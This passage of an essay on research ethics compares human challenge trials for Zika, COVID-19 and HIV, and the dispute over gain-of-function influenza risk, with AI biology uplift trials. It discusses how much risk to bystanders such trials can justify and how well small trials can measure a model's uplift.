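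The panel compared the Zika figure with the rate of serious adverse events in phase I trials, in which healthy people take a new drug mainly so that researchers can check its safety. That rate was about 0.31% of participants. The Zika figure is lower, but it covers only one known complication of a poorly understood virus, while the phase I figure covers every kind of serious event. The panel judged the known risks to be roughly equal. Because so much about Zika was still unknown, it said that only a high social benefit could justify the risks.

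The panel was stricter about outsiders. It said researchers should reduce outsiders' risk to "near-zero", because these people generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. It also worried that infecting people who had never agreed to take part would damage the public trust that vaccine researchers depend on to recruit large numbers of healthy people.

The panel used examples to explain "near-zero" and didn't put a number on it. In malaria and dengue trials, researchers could achieve it by isolating volunteers until they tested negative. These examples show that the standard was practical for some diseases, but they don't show that a slightly higher risk would be wrong when the potential benefit is very large. Frowe's objection to fixed limits applies here too.

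The possible harm to outsiders was severe. Among more than 400 pregnancies in a US registry of women with Zika, 6% ended with a birth defect. The figure was 11% when the woman was infected in the first trimester. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42% of pregnancies among infected women.

Isolation could not reliably prevent this harm, because nobody knew how long volunteers would remain infectious. One man had infected a partner between 34 and 41 days after he caught the virus, and traces of it could remain in semen for about six months. Nobody could explain how an infection had passed between a father and son in Utah. Most challenge trials keep volunteers in isolation for no more than ten days, and few people would agree to stay for months. The panel therefore wanted better evidence on how the virus spread before anyone ran a trial.

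It also suggested enrolling only women, even though the main danger is to unborn babies. Researchers can test a female volunteer for pregnancy, provide contraception and get her consent. The pregnant partner of a male volunteer might not know that she was at risk. Sexual transmission from women also seemed less common than from men.

Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the danger was smaller. In an interview for IRB Advisor's *Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, she said that more than 40,000 travel-related cases had led to only about 40 sexual transmissions, about 0.1%. At that rate, a trial that infected 20 people would have about a 2% chance of causing one sexual transmission if it took no precautions. The true rate could be higher, because most people with Zika have no symptoms and many infected partners would never have been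 tested. Durbin acknowledged that the evidence was also limited because the usual test detects pieces of the virus without showing whether the virus can still infect anyone.

### Why the panel doubted the benefit

The panel considered three reasons for running the trial. It gave little weight to learning about the virus for its own sake, because animal research and studies of patients could provide much of the same information.

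A better reason for a Zika challenge trial was to develop a vaccine sooner. A challenge trial had saved one dengue vaccine programme an estimated 18 months. But the panel found no sign that the National Institutes of Health, drug companies or the US Food and Drug Administration would wait for the results of a Zika challenge trial before going ahead with other vaccine trials or making key decisions. The trial might therefore put volunteers and outsiders at risk without changing anyone's plans.

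The third reason was that the outbreak might fade before researchers could run a field trial of a vaccine. A field trial needs enough people to catch the disease naturally, so a challenge trial might become the only practical way to prepare for the next outbreak. The panel found this the most convincing reason, but field trials still seemed possible in early 2017.

The panel required a challenge trial to be the best way to answer the question, compared with ethically acceptable alternatives. It thought that requiring the trial to be the only way would be too demanding in an emergency.

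### The trial that went ahead

By 2019, both of the panel's main objections had weakened. Palacios and Shah, who had served on the panel, reported that people without high levels of virus could transmit Zika for about 30 days. A mid-stage vaccine trial was recruiting slowly, a large field trial no longer looked feasible, and some companies had stopped working on Zika. Palacios and Shah concluded that a challenge trial could now have considerable value, provided it had independent review and a plan to protect bystanders.

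In February 2022, Durbin's team at Johns Hopkins began a trial that infected volunteers with Zika. US regulators and the World Health Organization had judged the team's approach safe and scientifically important, according to NewsNation's *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments*. The trial's registration, *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models*, called for up to 56 volunteers, with two groups of women enrolled before two groups of men.

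The first 28 volunteers were women, 20 of whom received the Zika virus. All 20 became infected and had mild illness, as Healio reported in *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023). They stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus and used birth control for another two months.

CenterWatch's *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models* listed the trial as completed in April 2025. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025), a report on a meeting of challenge trial researchers, says that women and men tolerated both strains well. A later trial used one of the two strains to test whether a dengue vaccine or an earlier Zika infection protects people against Zika, according to Veeva's *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of TV003 or previous Zika infection*.

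Scientists still did not know how long men stay infectious. *A mouse model of Zika virus sexual transmission* (2026) notes that most known sexual transmissions happened within 19 days of the first symptoms, but researchers have found infectious virus in semen after as long as 69 days. The 30-day estimate may therefore have been too low for some men. Starting with women allowed the team to learn how the strains behaved before enrolling men, who were more likely to pass the virus on.

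Under the panel's plan, volunteers could withdraw from the research at once and have researchers stop collecting their data, but they might have to stay in isolation until they were no longer infectious. Volunteers would have to know this before enrolling, and anyone who thought their confinement was unjustified would need someone to complain to. The panel thought any outsider who caught Zika from the trial should receive free care and compensation for financial losses.

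### COVID-19 and a looser standard

In 2020, Shah and other ethicists proposed a less strict test for challenge trials with the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers would have to minimise the risk to outsiders, and any remaining risk would have to be reasonable given the study's social value and below an upper limit. In principle, a trial with more social value could expose outsiders to more risk, up to that limit.

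In London in 2021, a British team began the first trial to infect volunteers with the COVID-19 virus. The team gave a small dose to 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29, and 18 became infected. The volunteers stayed isolated in hospital for at least 14 days after exposure. Nobody became seriously ill, but most of those infected lost some of their sense of smell, and a few hadn't fully recovered it six months later.

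This trial is weak evidence for the looser standard, because strict isolation would probably have satisfied the Zika panel as well. The two standards would lead to different decisions only if researchers could not isolate participants properly or had to let one leave while still infectious. The London trial doesn't show how much risk the 2020 test would have allowed in those cases.

### HIV trials that rely on participants and partners

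Some HIV trials let participants go home when they might infect others. In the cure trials that Colby described, participants stop taking the drugs that control the virus. The virus can take weeks or months to return, so keeping everyone in hospital would be impractical.

Researchers instead screen out people whose circumstances make transmission more likely, counsel participants about safer sex, and test their blood often so they can restart the usual drugs if the virus returns. They may also offer partners drugs that prevent infection.

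These precautions can fail. Counselling did not prevent the two infections that Colby reported at OHRP's workshop. Preventive drugs should protect partners better than advice alone, but partners have to know about the risk and take the drugs properly. A casual partner may never hear about the risk or the drugs. Partners who become infected can expect effective treatment but will need it for life.

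So researchers have not applied the near-zero standard everywhere. In HIV trials, they seem to accept the risk to participants' partners because they see no other way to find out whether a treatment can control HIV without daily drugs. Another possible justification is that participants already had the virus and could stop taking their drugs outside a trial too. That seems less likely to be the reason, because the trial creates most of the danger to their partners. Most participants would otherwise have kept taking the drugs, which almost entirely prevent sexual transmission.

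### Whether one more infection matters where a disease is common

Risk to outsiders might also be allowed to exceed near-zero in places where many people already catch the disease. The scientists and ethicists whom Jamrozik and Selgelid interviewed disagreed strongly about whether a small added risk matters there. One African scientist thought the risk to outsiders was largely theoretical if local drugs worked against the strain and the risk was not much greater than the one they already faced. A European or British scientist stressed that even if a trial added very little to the total number of infections, one of the added infections could kill somebody.

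Both positions are partly right. If 10,000 people in a city catch malaria each year, one more case hardly changes the total, and some residents may already be partly immune. A high local rate can also make a volunteer's infection less likely to add a case, because an outsider infected by the volunteer might have caught malaria anyway. But a person who would not otherwise have caught it is just as ill as they would be in a city without malaria.

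Researchers can often avoid the dispute. Several malaria trials took place in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease, even though malaria was common elsewhere in the country. In Thailand, researchers studying diarrhoeal infections kept participants in hospital or took strict precautions to stop the infection from spreading. The European or British scientist thought researchers should pay for containment if it was possible.

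A high existing risk may result from injustice. Jamrozik and Selgelid discuss the Willowbrook studies, in which American researchers infected institutionalised children with hepatitis, partly on the ground that the disease was already widespread in the overcrowded institution. Few people would defend the studies today. Jamrozik and Selgelid use the example to discuss participants, but the same concern applies to outsiders. Researchers should consider how much risk they add and be careful about using bad conditions to excuse it.

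An AI company could similarly argue that participants in an uplift trial learn little they couldn't get from models already available to the public. If true, that is a good reason to think the trial adds little risk. But the argument is less comfortable for a company that released those models itself, because it would be relying on a danger it helped to create.

### How an uplift trial differs

An uplift trial might expose outsiders to an infection, a hazardous skill or both. Experience from challenge trials is much more useful for infections than for hazardous skills.

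| | Challenge trial | Uplift trial that teaches a hazardous skill |
|---|---|---|
| What participants may take home | A known strain | Whatever they managed to learn |
| How long it lasts | Usually days to weeks, sometimes months | Possibly years, though it may fade |
| What organisers can measure | Infection and levels of virus | Skill, but not how someone will use it |
| Containment | Isolation until tests are negative | Limits on who learns what, but little after they leave |
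| Remedy | Treatment for some infections and medical care for others | None that removes the skill |
| How outsiders come to harm | Often through ordinary contact | Through somebody's deliberate or careless act |

Challenge researchers choose the strain, the dose and the moment of exposure, so they know whom to isolate and when to begin. But a novice who makes a mistake at the bench in an AI trial could receive any dose on any day without noticing. Active Site's participants came for up to 39 sessions, and isolating everyone after each one would have taken most of the summer. Organisers of a hazardous trial would need to choose an agent that is safe even when participants handle it badly, or keep everyone on site until the end.

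The lack of a cure doesn't by itself rule out a challenge trial. Zika had no specific treatment, and dengue has no antiviral drug, as Chhabra, Chia and colleagues note in *A systematic review of dengue controlled human infection studies* (2026). The dengue trials they review used weakened strains. Surrogate tasks in uplift trials similarly make what participants leave with less dangerous.

A dangerous skill is better compared to an infection that doesn't go away. The Zika panel noted that researchers generally consider HIV and tuberculosis unsuitable for deliberate infection, because both can remain hidden in the body and are very hard to eradicate. Organisers who teach a novice a dangerous skill also create something they can't later remove. Testing experts is closer to the HIV treatment trials, because the experts already have much of the skill. If the trial adds only temporary access to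 a powerful model, organisers can withdraw that access afterwards, but not what the experts learned from the model, which could be more dangerous in an expert's hands than in a novice's.

Comparing skills with infections can also exaggerate the danger. A volunteer with Zika can infect a partner without knowing it, whereas somebody has to use a skill before it harms anyone. Almost no participants in an uplift trial will ever try to hurt people. Harm from a skill may therefore be far less likely than harm from an infection, but it could be much worse.

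That makes the near-zero standard hard to apply. Active Site's trial probably met it, because the materials were harmless and the techniques were ordinary. Organisers of a trial that taught a hazardous process would struggle to show that they met it. Zika researchers could take samples from every volunteer and learn when each stopped carrying the virus. Following up participants in an uplift trial would reveal much less. Even if organisers somehow established that none of 153 former participants had misused their skills, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 2% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). That would be far too high if a single case could kill thousands of people. The organisers would have to rely mainly on judgements about which participants might misuse the skill and how much the trial added to what those participants could already do.

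The Zika researchers also benefited from waiting. In the about five years between the panel's report and the first infections, scientists learned more about transmission, and the fading outbreak strengthened the case for a trial. Delay would be a much bigger problem for an uplift trial meant to inform the release of a particular model, because the company might release that model and several successors before researchers had resolved the uncertainty. This is a reason to study the risks of hazardous designs before a company needs the answer, and to use a safer test if that work isn't finished in time.

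## How much risk to bystanders is too much

Ethicists have proposed three limits on the risk a study can pose to people who never agreed to it. The strictest is the Zika panel's "near-zero" risk. The others are minimal risk, which US regulations already apply to some participants, and reasonable risk, an idea from negligence law. All three are hard to apply when the worst outcome is an epidemic, because researchers can disagree enormously about how likely one is.

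### Near zero, minimal or reasonable

Fernandez Lynch sat on the Zika panel and later questioned its standard. At OHRP's workshop she, like Shah, compared bystanders with participants whom researchers enrol under a waiver of consent. Researchers may expose these participants to minimal risk, but the near-zero standard would forbid exposing a participant's flatmate to the same risk. She saw no need to protect the flatmate more, so she thought the comparison supported minimal risk as the limit for both.

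Her objection to a near-zero limit on bystander risk holds even if bystanders and participants differ morally. If, as Walen argues, researchers need consent from bystanders less often than from participants, a tighter limit for bystanders is even stranger.

One defence of the near-zero standard is that researchers can usually meet it. The panel relied on the record of Phase I trials and earlier challenge trials, which had typically brought the risk to outsiders close to zero. But this is mainly a reason to make researchers reduce risk as far as they can, which all three standards can require. It doesn't show what researchers should do when some risk remains.

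A better defence is that waivers of consent usually apply to very low-risk studies. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* summarises 14 guidelines, all of which require that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and mere inconvenience isn't enough. Researchers often want waivers to compare treatments already in use, one of which the patient would have received anyway. Some of the guidelines count only the risk that the research adds to ordinary care, so participants under a waiver may face almost no added risk. A neighbour of a hazardous laboratory would not otherwise have faced the hazard at all, so a limit based on "the risks of daily life" could allow researchers to add more risk for the neighbour than they usually add for the patient.

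Fernandez Lynch also looked for cases in which US rules let researchers impose more than minimal risk on people who can't consent. She found emergency research on unconscious patients, studies in which a surrogate consents for someone else, and studies of pregnant women that affect the foetus. She thought none of these was a good analogy for bystanders. An emergency treatment might save the patient, a surrogate speaks for one particular person, and a pregnant woman usually cares about the foetus. A laboratory's neighbour typically won't benefit from a treatment and has nobody to decide for them.

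Outside research, the law often tolerates more than minimal risk. Under the negligence standard, someone who injures another person without their consent is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Fernandez Lynch listed three things that a reasonable person considers: which social interests the activity would advance or impede, whether a less risky approach exists, and whether people could protect themselves from the harm. An uplift trial would do badly on these criteria if it used a hazardous organism where a harmless one would answer the question, or if its organisers kept neighbours from learning what to watch for.

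Fernandez Lynch's choice between minimal and reasonable risk depends on whether research risks are special. The present system treats them as special and gives them their own oversight. She leans tentatively towards treating them like other risks, which would mean a reasonableness test for both bystanders and non-consenting participants. This seems right about the physical danger, since a leak from a research laboratory harms a neighbour no more than the same leak from a factory. But a factory's owners usually know what they will produce, whereas researchers don't know whether a study will teach them anything useful. Shah gave this uncertainty as one reason to cap research risk, along with researchers' greater knowledge of the danger and the need to preserve public trust.

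The main weakness of the reasonableness test is its vagueness. Fernandez Lynch called the idea amorphous and noted that courts define it through precedent. Reviewers have no body of decisions about novices in laboratories comparable to the many court rulings on careless drivers. Resnik suggested considering, among other things, the social benefit of the activity, whether the risk is distributed fairly and imposed through a fair process, and whether the assessment uses the best evidence or only gut feelings. Herington added that people differ in their ability to protect themselves. For example, a warning that would be enough for one neighbour may do little for another with a weakened immune system.

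These considerations give a committee topics to discuss but no limit on acceptable risk. One careful committee could approve a trial that another would reject, and organisers could look for the more lenient one. A minimal-risk limit is more predictable, but a committee using it would have to reject a trial just above the limit even if its results could prevent a disaster. The 2020 proposal for COVID-19 challenge trials combined reasonableness with an upper limit. This has some of the advantages of both approaches, but somebody still has to set the limit.

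### Why a limit for each person isn't enough

Researchers usually describe these limits as the risk to one person. An invented example shows why that can go badly wrong. Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added together:

$$E = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

Suppose that Trial A has 150 participants. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of infecting one contact, and the infection kills 1% of the people who catch it. Trial B has a 1 in 10 million chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected deaths are

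$$E_A = 150 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 0.00015$$

$$E_B = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.1$$

Trial B causes almost 700 times as many expected deaths as Trial A, but if the risk is spread evenly over eight billion people, it adds only about 1 in 80 billion to each person's chance of dying. In Trial A, each contact faces a 1 in a million chance of dying from the infection. A committee with a limit of 1 in 10 million per person would reject Trial A and approve Trial B.

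Reviewers make this mistake if they apply either a near-zero-risk or a minimal-risk standard to one person at a time. They can avoid it with a reasonableness test, but only if they consider everyone's interests together.

Committees therefore need a limit on total expected harm as well as a limit for each person. A limit on the total isn't enough by itself, because 0.1 expected deaths could also mean that one tenant upstairs has a 10% chance of dying. Few people would accept that risk, even if nobody else was in danger.

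Some people will object to calling Trial B the more dangerous one because it will almost certainly hurt nobody, but that also makes its danger harder to discover from experience. If organisers ran Trial A a hundred times, they would have about a 78% chance of infecting at least one contact, and might then improve their precautions. If they ran Trial B a thousand times, they would have a 99.99% chance of seeing no outbreak. A committee that had badly underestimated Trial B's danger could go on approving it for decades without finding out.

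The calculation for Trial B also depends on the figure of 1 in 10 million, which was made up for the example. In practice, experts who start from the same accident records can reach very different estimates.

### Two estimates that differ by a factor of 40 million

In 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air between mammals, often called gain-of-function research. The pause followed a dispute over experiments on H5N1, a bird influenza virus that rarely infects people but has killed many of those known to have caught it. Researchers had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to study human influenza.

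Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security, supported the pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave an illustrative estimate of the danger for one laboratory working for one year:

1. US laboratories holding especially dangerous organisms and toxins recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per year.
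2. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start an outbreak that spread widely.
3. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
4. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the new virus might kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

They concluded that a year's work would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. (The paper gives the death toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but its inputs produce about 17 million, and the figure of 2,000 expected deaths also requires roughly that toll.) They invited others to challenge the numbers.

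Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had made one of the ferret-transmissible viruses. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) adjusted the estimate for his laboratory's precautions. He calculated that an infection there would spread beyond the infected worker less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, noting that the planet is only about five billion years old.

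His estimate per laboratory-year is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap is the product of eight changes, which Lipsitch and Inglesby mostly rejected in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Counts ten workers, where the average laboratory in the data had about 34 | 3.4 | People with permission to enter spend very different amounts of time inside |
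| Counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | A record of zero doesn't show that the rate is low |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | The accident data already reflect some vaccination, and a vaccine may not work on a new strain |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure, and the drug has to work |
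| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and it assumes that somebody detects the infection in time |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | Researchers chose ferrets because they resemble humans in this respect |

Most of the difference comes from three round numbers: 10 for containment, 100 for reduced shedding and 100 for quarantine. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective the containment measures were, though he considered his figure conservative. Removing his factors for containment and quarantine, replacing the 100 for shedding with 8 and keeping everything else changes his answer from once in 33 billion years to about once in 2.7 million. Even at that rate, a pandemic that killed 17 million people would amount to about six expected deaths per year of work.

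In their reply about the absence of viral infections from the US data, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that if an event hasn't happened in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not much below their original 0.2%. They also show that such infections do happen, listing countries where they had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories, including China, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

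The strongest objection to Fouchier's method is that most of his factors assume an accident inside his laboratory, where workers are vaccinated and somebody notices when equipment fails. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, mistakenly believing it was safe. Quarantining workers at the laboratory that sent the material does not protect people at the laboratory that received it, who don't know it is dangerous. This kind of accident could account for most of the total risk, however small the other risks become.

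Fouchier also objected, fairly, that an average across many laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and that it would be unreasonable to ignore better equipment. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should account for these precautions, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much weight to give them.

They also noticed that if adapting a virus to ferrets makes it less dangerous to humans, the experiments carry less risk but are also less useful for predicting human pandemics. In their example, if only a quarter of the strains were dangerous to people, the estimated risk would fall by three quarters, and health officials who relied on the experiments would raise a false alarm three times out of four. Surrogate tasks in uplift trials involve a similar but weaker tradeoff. Growing harmless cells requires much the same technique as growing infected ones, so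 a safe surrogate can still measure the relevant skill.

A later analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance of a pandemic from accidents in this kind of research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Even after a long professional assessment, the top of the range was 50 times the bottom. The estimate covers the whole country's work, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates for one laboratory. The paper doubles it to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

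### What the accident record can tell a reviewer

US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or a further case. This is good evidence that most laboratory accidents don't harm outsiders, but weak evidence about a highly contagious virus, because none of the eleven infections involved a virus.

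The record of escapes into the wider public is more worrying. Published reports describe about 70 laboratory leaks that led to outbreaks, including escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China in 2003 and 2004. A BMJ feature by Chris Baraniuk, included in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, describes leaks as historically "not uncommon". These reports can't be used to calculate a leak rate, because nobody has counted the hours of laboratory work involved, and they leave out leaks that nobody recognised or reported.

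The cause of the 1977 influenza epidemic is still disputed. Some researchers attribute it to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and notes that researchers at the time worked with limited containment and tested influenza strains on people. If one of those tests started the epidemic, a human trial harmed a huge number of bystanders.

The most useful figure for an uplift trial may come from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Lipsitch and Inglesby report that its level 3 laboratories recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 people working full time for a year. Active Site's participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in and around their laboratory. At the institute's rate, a trial with that many participant hours and infectious material would have about a 10% chance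 of infecting at least one person.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. The institute's workers handled different organisms under stricter containment, and some of the data are more than 40 years old. The workers were also skilled, whereas an uplift trial has novices do the lab work and gives half of them advice from an AI system. Homeland Security Newswire reports that when SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed transcripts from the Active Site trial, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Reviewers should therefore be wary of using accident rates from professional laboratories as an upper estimate.

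An infected novice endangers bystanders mainly if the organism can pass between people. Otherwise, the harm mostly stops with the novice, who at least agreed to take part. For a transmissible organism, reviewers need the probability of onward spread, and the influenza models' estimates of it differed twelvefold.

For skills, reviewers don't have even a poor accident record to start from. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that deliberate misuse is especially difficult, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence, partly because malicious people are unpredictable. A former participant might decide to hurt someone because of motives that didn't exist during the trial. A committee probably shouldn't trust a risk estimate made by multiplying guesses about those motives.

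### Ethical tests for research that endangers the public

Several ethicists have tried to judge pathogen research without relying on a single estimate. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) take two conditions from the Nuremberg Code. An experiment that puts human life at risk must offer enough humanitarian benefit to offset the risk, and researchers must have no safer way to get that benefit.

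The code was written for experiments on people, whereas the influenza studies used ferrets. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research*, argue that the same principles should apply to research that threatens public health even when it has no human subjects. This seems right, because a study that could infect a city endangers its residents whether the subjects are volunteers or ferrets. The argument is also relevant to uplift trials, which do have human subjects, because it implies that reviewers should check the risk to the public as well as to the volunteers.

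The condition about safer means is especially useful when nobody trusts the risk estimates. A committee can see that a harmless virus is safer than a contagious one without knowing whether a trial's chance of an outbreak is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. If the harmless virus would answer the question almost as well, the committee can reject the contagious one without settling a dispute like the one between Fouchier and his critics.

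This condition is less useful when the safer design loses something important. Organisers could always claim that a harmless surrogate leaves some doubt about the real task, because every surrogate does. The committee would then have to decide whether removing that doubt is worth the extra danger, and that decision again depends on the missing probability.

Selgelid treats acceptability as a matter of degree. He thinks research is easier to justify when its question is important, its benefits are proportionate to its risks, and researchers have minimised the risks and can manage those that remain. He also considers whether the risks and benefits are distributed fairly, whether the decision has democratic support, and whether people in other countries have a say. Committees often think this way too, since one fact rarely decides whether a trial is approved.

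The weakness of Selgelid's approach is that a high score on one consideration might seem to excuse a very low score on another. The importance of a research question doesn't make an escaped virus easier to control, so for a trial that could start a pandemic, manageability seems more like a condition organisers must meet than one consideration among several. Selgelid's more flexible approach is sensible when the worst possible accident is a small chemical burn.

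### When nobody can estimate the probability

A committee that can't estimate a probability can still ask how low it would have to be. If the committee would tolerate $T$ expected deaths among outsiders and the worst outcome would kill $N$ people, the probability of that outcome must be no higher than

$$p_{\max} = \frac{T}{N}$$

Suppose a committee will tolerate 0.001 expected deaths. If the worst accident would kill one person, its probability has to be below 1 in 1,000. If it would kill a million people, the probability has to be below 1 in a billion.

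Under the statistical rule about zero events, organisers would need about 3,000 trials without the fatal accident to support the first figure, and three billion to support the second. They might reach 3,000 by combining safety records from many similar but less hazardous projects. No record could establish the second figure, so the committee would have to rely on an engineering argument like Fouchier's, which depends on guesses about how well each precaution works.

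A committee could limit how bad the worst plausible outcome may be, rather than how likely it is. It might prohibit organisms that spread between people, or any set of tasks whose products could combine into something dangerous. The best argument for this cap is that it still protects people when organisers have badly underestimated the accident rate. Reviewers can also check an inventory before a trial starts, which is much easier than checking a claim about a 1 in a billion event.

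The drawback is that the cap applies regardless of how good a team's precautions are. An extremely careful team working with a contagious organism would be refused just as a reckless one would, even if the careful team's trial would be far more informative. Estimating the worst case also takes some judgement, since novices may make something the organisers didn't foresee. And a cap on materials does little to stop participants from gaining dangerous skills, unless it also limits how much of a dangerous process any one participant can learn.

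A precautionary committee could instead allow hazardous materials but assume the worse end of any credible range of risk estimates until someone produces better evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby reason this way when they object to Fouchier's unsupported factors of 10 and 100. *A Plea for Caution* proposes a practical version for the modified H5N1 viruses, which would restrict the work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security and require each project to offer a considerable gain in preventing a future pandemic.

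The argument for precaution is that wrongly approving a trial can be worse than wrongly delaying it. Organisers can usually run a delayed trial later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Even a small chance that a reassuring estimate is wrong can also account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose a reviewer is 99.9% confident in Fouchier's estimate and gives the remaining 0.1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The reviewer should then expect about two deaths per laboratory-year, almost all of them from the possibility that Fouchier is wrong.

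This reasoning can be taken too far, because someone could invent a catastrophic scenario for any trial, give it a tiny probability and use it to forbid the trial. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate deserves some weight because it starts from recorded infections. A scenario with no mechanism or evidence behind it deserves less, though the line between the two won't always be clear.

Too much precaution can also keep a trial from answering its question. At OHRP's workshop, Eyal asked whether HIV cure trials might protect third parties too much. If researchers restart the usual drugs at the first trace of virus, they may never learn whether the new treatment would have controlled it. Colby didn't think current trials were overprotective, and said researchers now allowed a bit more risk than they had at first. In an uplift trial, if supervisors stopped a novice before every possible mistake, researchers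 couldn't measure how much the model helped. Delaying a trial is also risky if a company releases a dangerous model while the committee waits for better evidence.

A committee might refuse a trial design outright if it concludes that no precautions organisers can offer would make the trial acceptable. In 2015, Lipsitch argued that research on potential pandemic pathogens should stop altogether because it was exceptionally risky and had little public health benefit, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*. The best argument for refusal is that a committee would otherwise face the same dispute with every application, and a single wrong approval could cause the harm it was trying to prevent. After a clear refusal, organisers also know early to put their effort into a safer design.

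Refusing a trial may leave some questions unanswered. It also doesn't stop a less careful group from running the same trial elsewhere. That is a poor reason to approve the trial, though, since anyone could use the same excuse. Fouchier argued that natural pandemics, which had arrived about every 30 years over the previous century, were far more likely than one from a laboratory. That comparison would favour a risky study only if the study reduced the danger from natural pandemics by more than the danger it created.

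For infectious materials, capping the worst possible harm seems better than relying on precaution alone. Current uplift trials can use harmless organisms, so organisers lose relatively little by keeping to them, and the committee does not have to defend a probability that nobody can test. If organisers want novices to handle a virus that spreads easily between people, the cap would rule out the trial, just as outright refusal would.

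Skills are harder to deal with this way, because no inventory shows how much harm a person could do with what they have learned. If a trial teaches participants only a common technique, uncertainty about their motives matters little. If it would enable someone to complete a process that could kill thousands of people, screening can't give the committee enough confidence in every participant. The committee should then require the organisers to divide the process among different people or omit a step that makes it dangerous.

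## Whether the safety value is large enough

A trial can respect every limit on risk and still not be worth running. Its social value has to justify whatever risk remains, so the organisers would have to make something like this argument:

1. The trial will show something new about how dangerous an AI system is.
2. Somebody who can act on that information will do so.
3. Their action will prevent more harm than the trial risks causing.
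4. No safer study would do as well.

Medical ethicists ask much the same of first-in-human drug trials. Habets, van Delden and Bredenoord (2014), in *The social value of clinical research*, argue that exposing people to harm has to be justified by how much a new treatment could improve people's lives, and that gaining knowledge isn't enough. They separate this from whether the study's design can answer its question, and from whether the trial is likely to bring the treatment closer to use. In an uplift trial, a safeguard takes the place of the treatment. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would have no social value if no company or government would change its safeguards in response to any result.

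Habets and colleagues also want to require that a study have social value before anyone weighs its risks. They contrast the Nuremberg Code, which requires useful results for society, with the Declaration of Helsinki as it stood in 2014, which only weighed a study's importance against its risks. The difference matters for trials with harmless materials, whose risks are so small that almost any benefit would outweigh them. A committee that only compared risks and benefits could approve a nearly pointless trial.

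### What a trial of 153 people can rule out

How much a trial can show depends partly on its statistical power, the probability of getting a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence at Active Site. With 150 participants, they would have had 90% power to detect a gap that large. But so few people finished that the power was much lower. Using the internet group's actual success rate, they later calculated that they had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

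Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from about 6.6% to 12.3%. A trial of this size would miss an improvement that large about 64% of the time. If someone had initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference, learning only that the result wasn't significant should still leave them thinking there was about a 40% chance that AI doubled the odds. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group did slightly worse, but Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed that.

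A study that would give the same answer whether or not a model was dangerous can't improve anyone's decision, so no benefit would justify even a small risk to its participants. An underpowered study can also do harm if a company takes "no significant difference" to mean "no difference" and drops a safeguard it needed.

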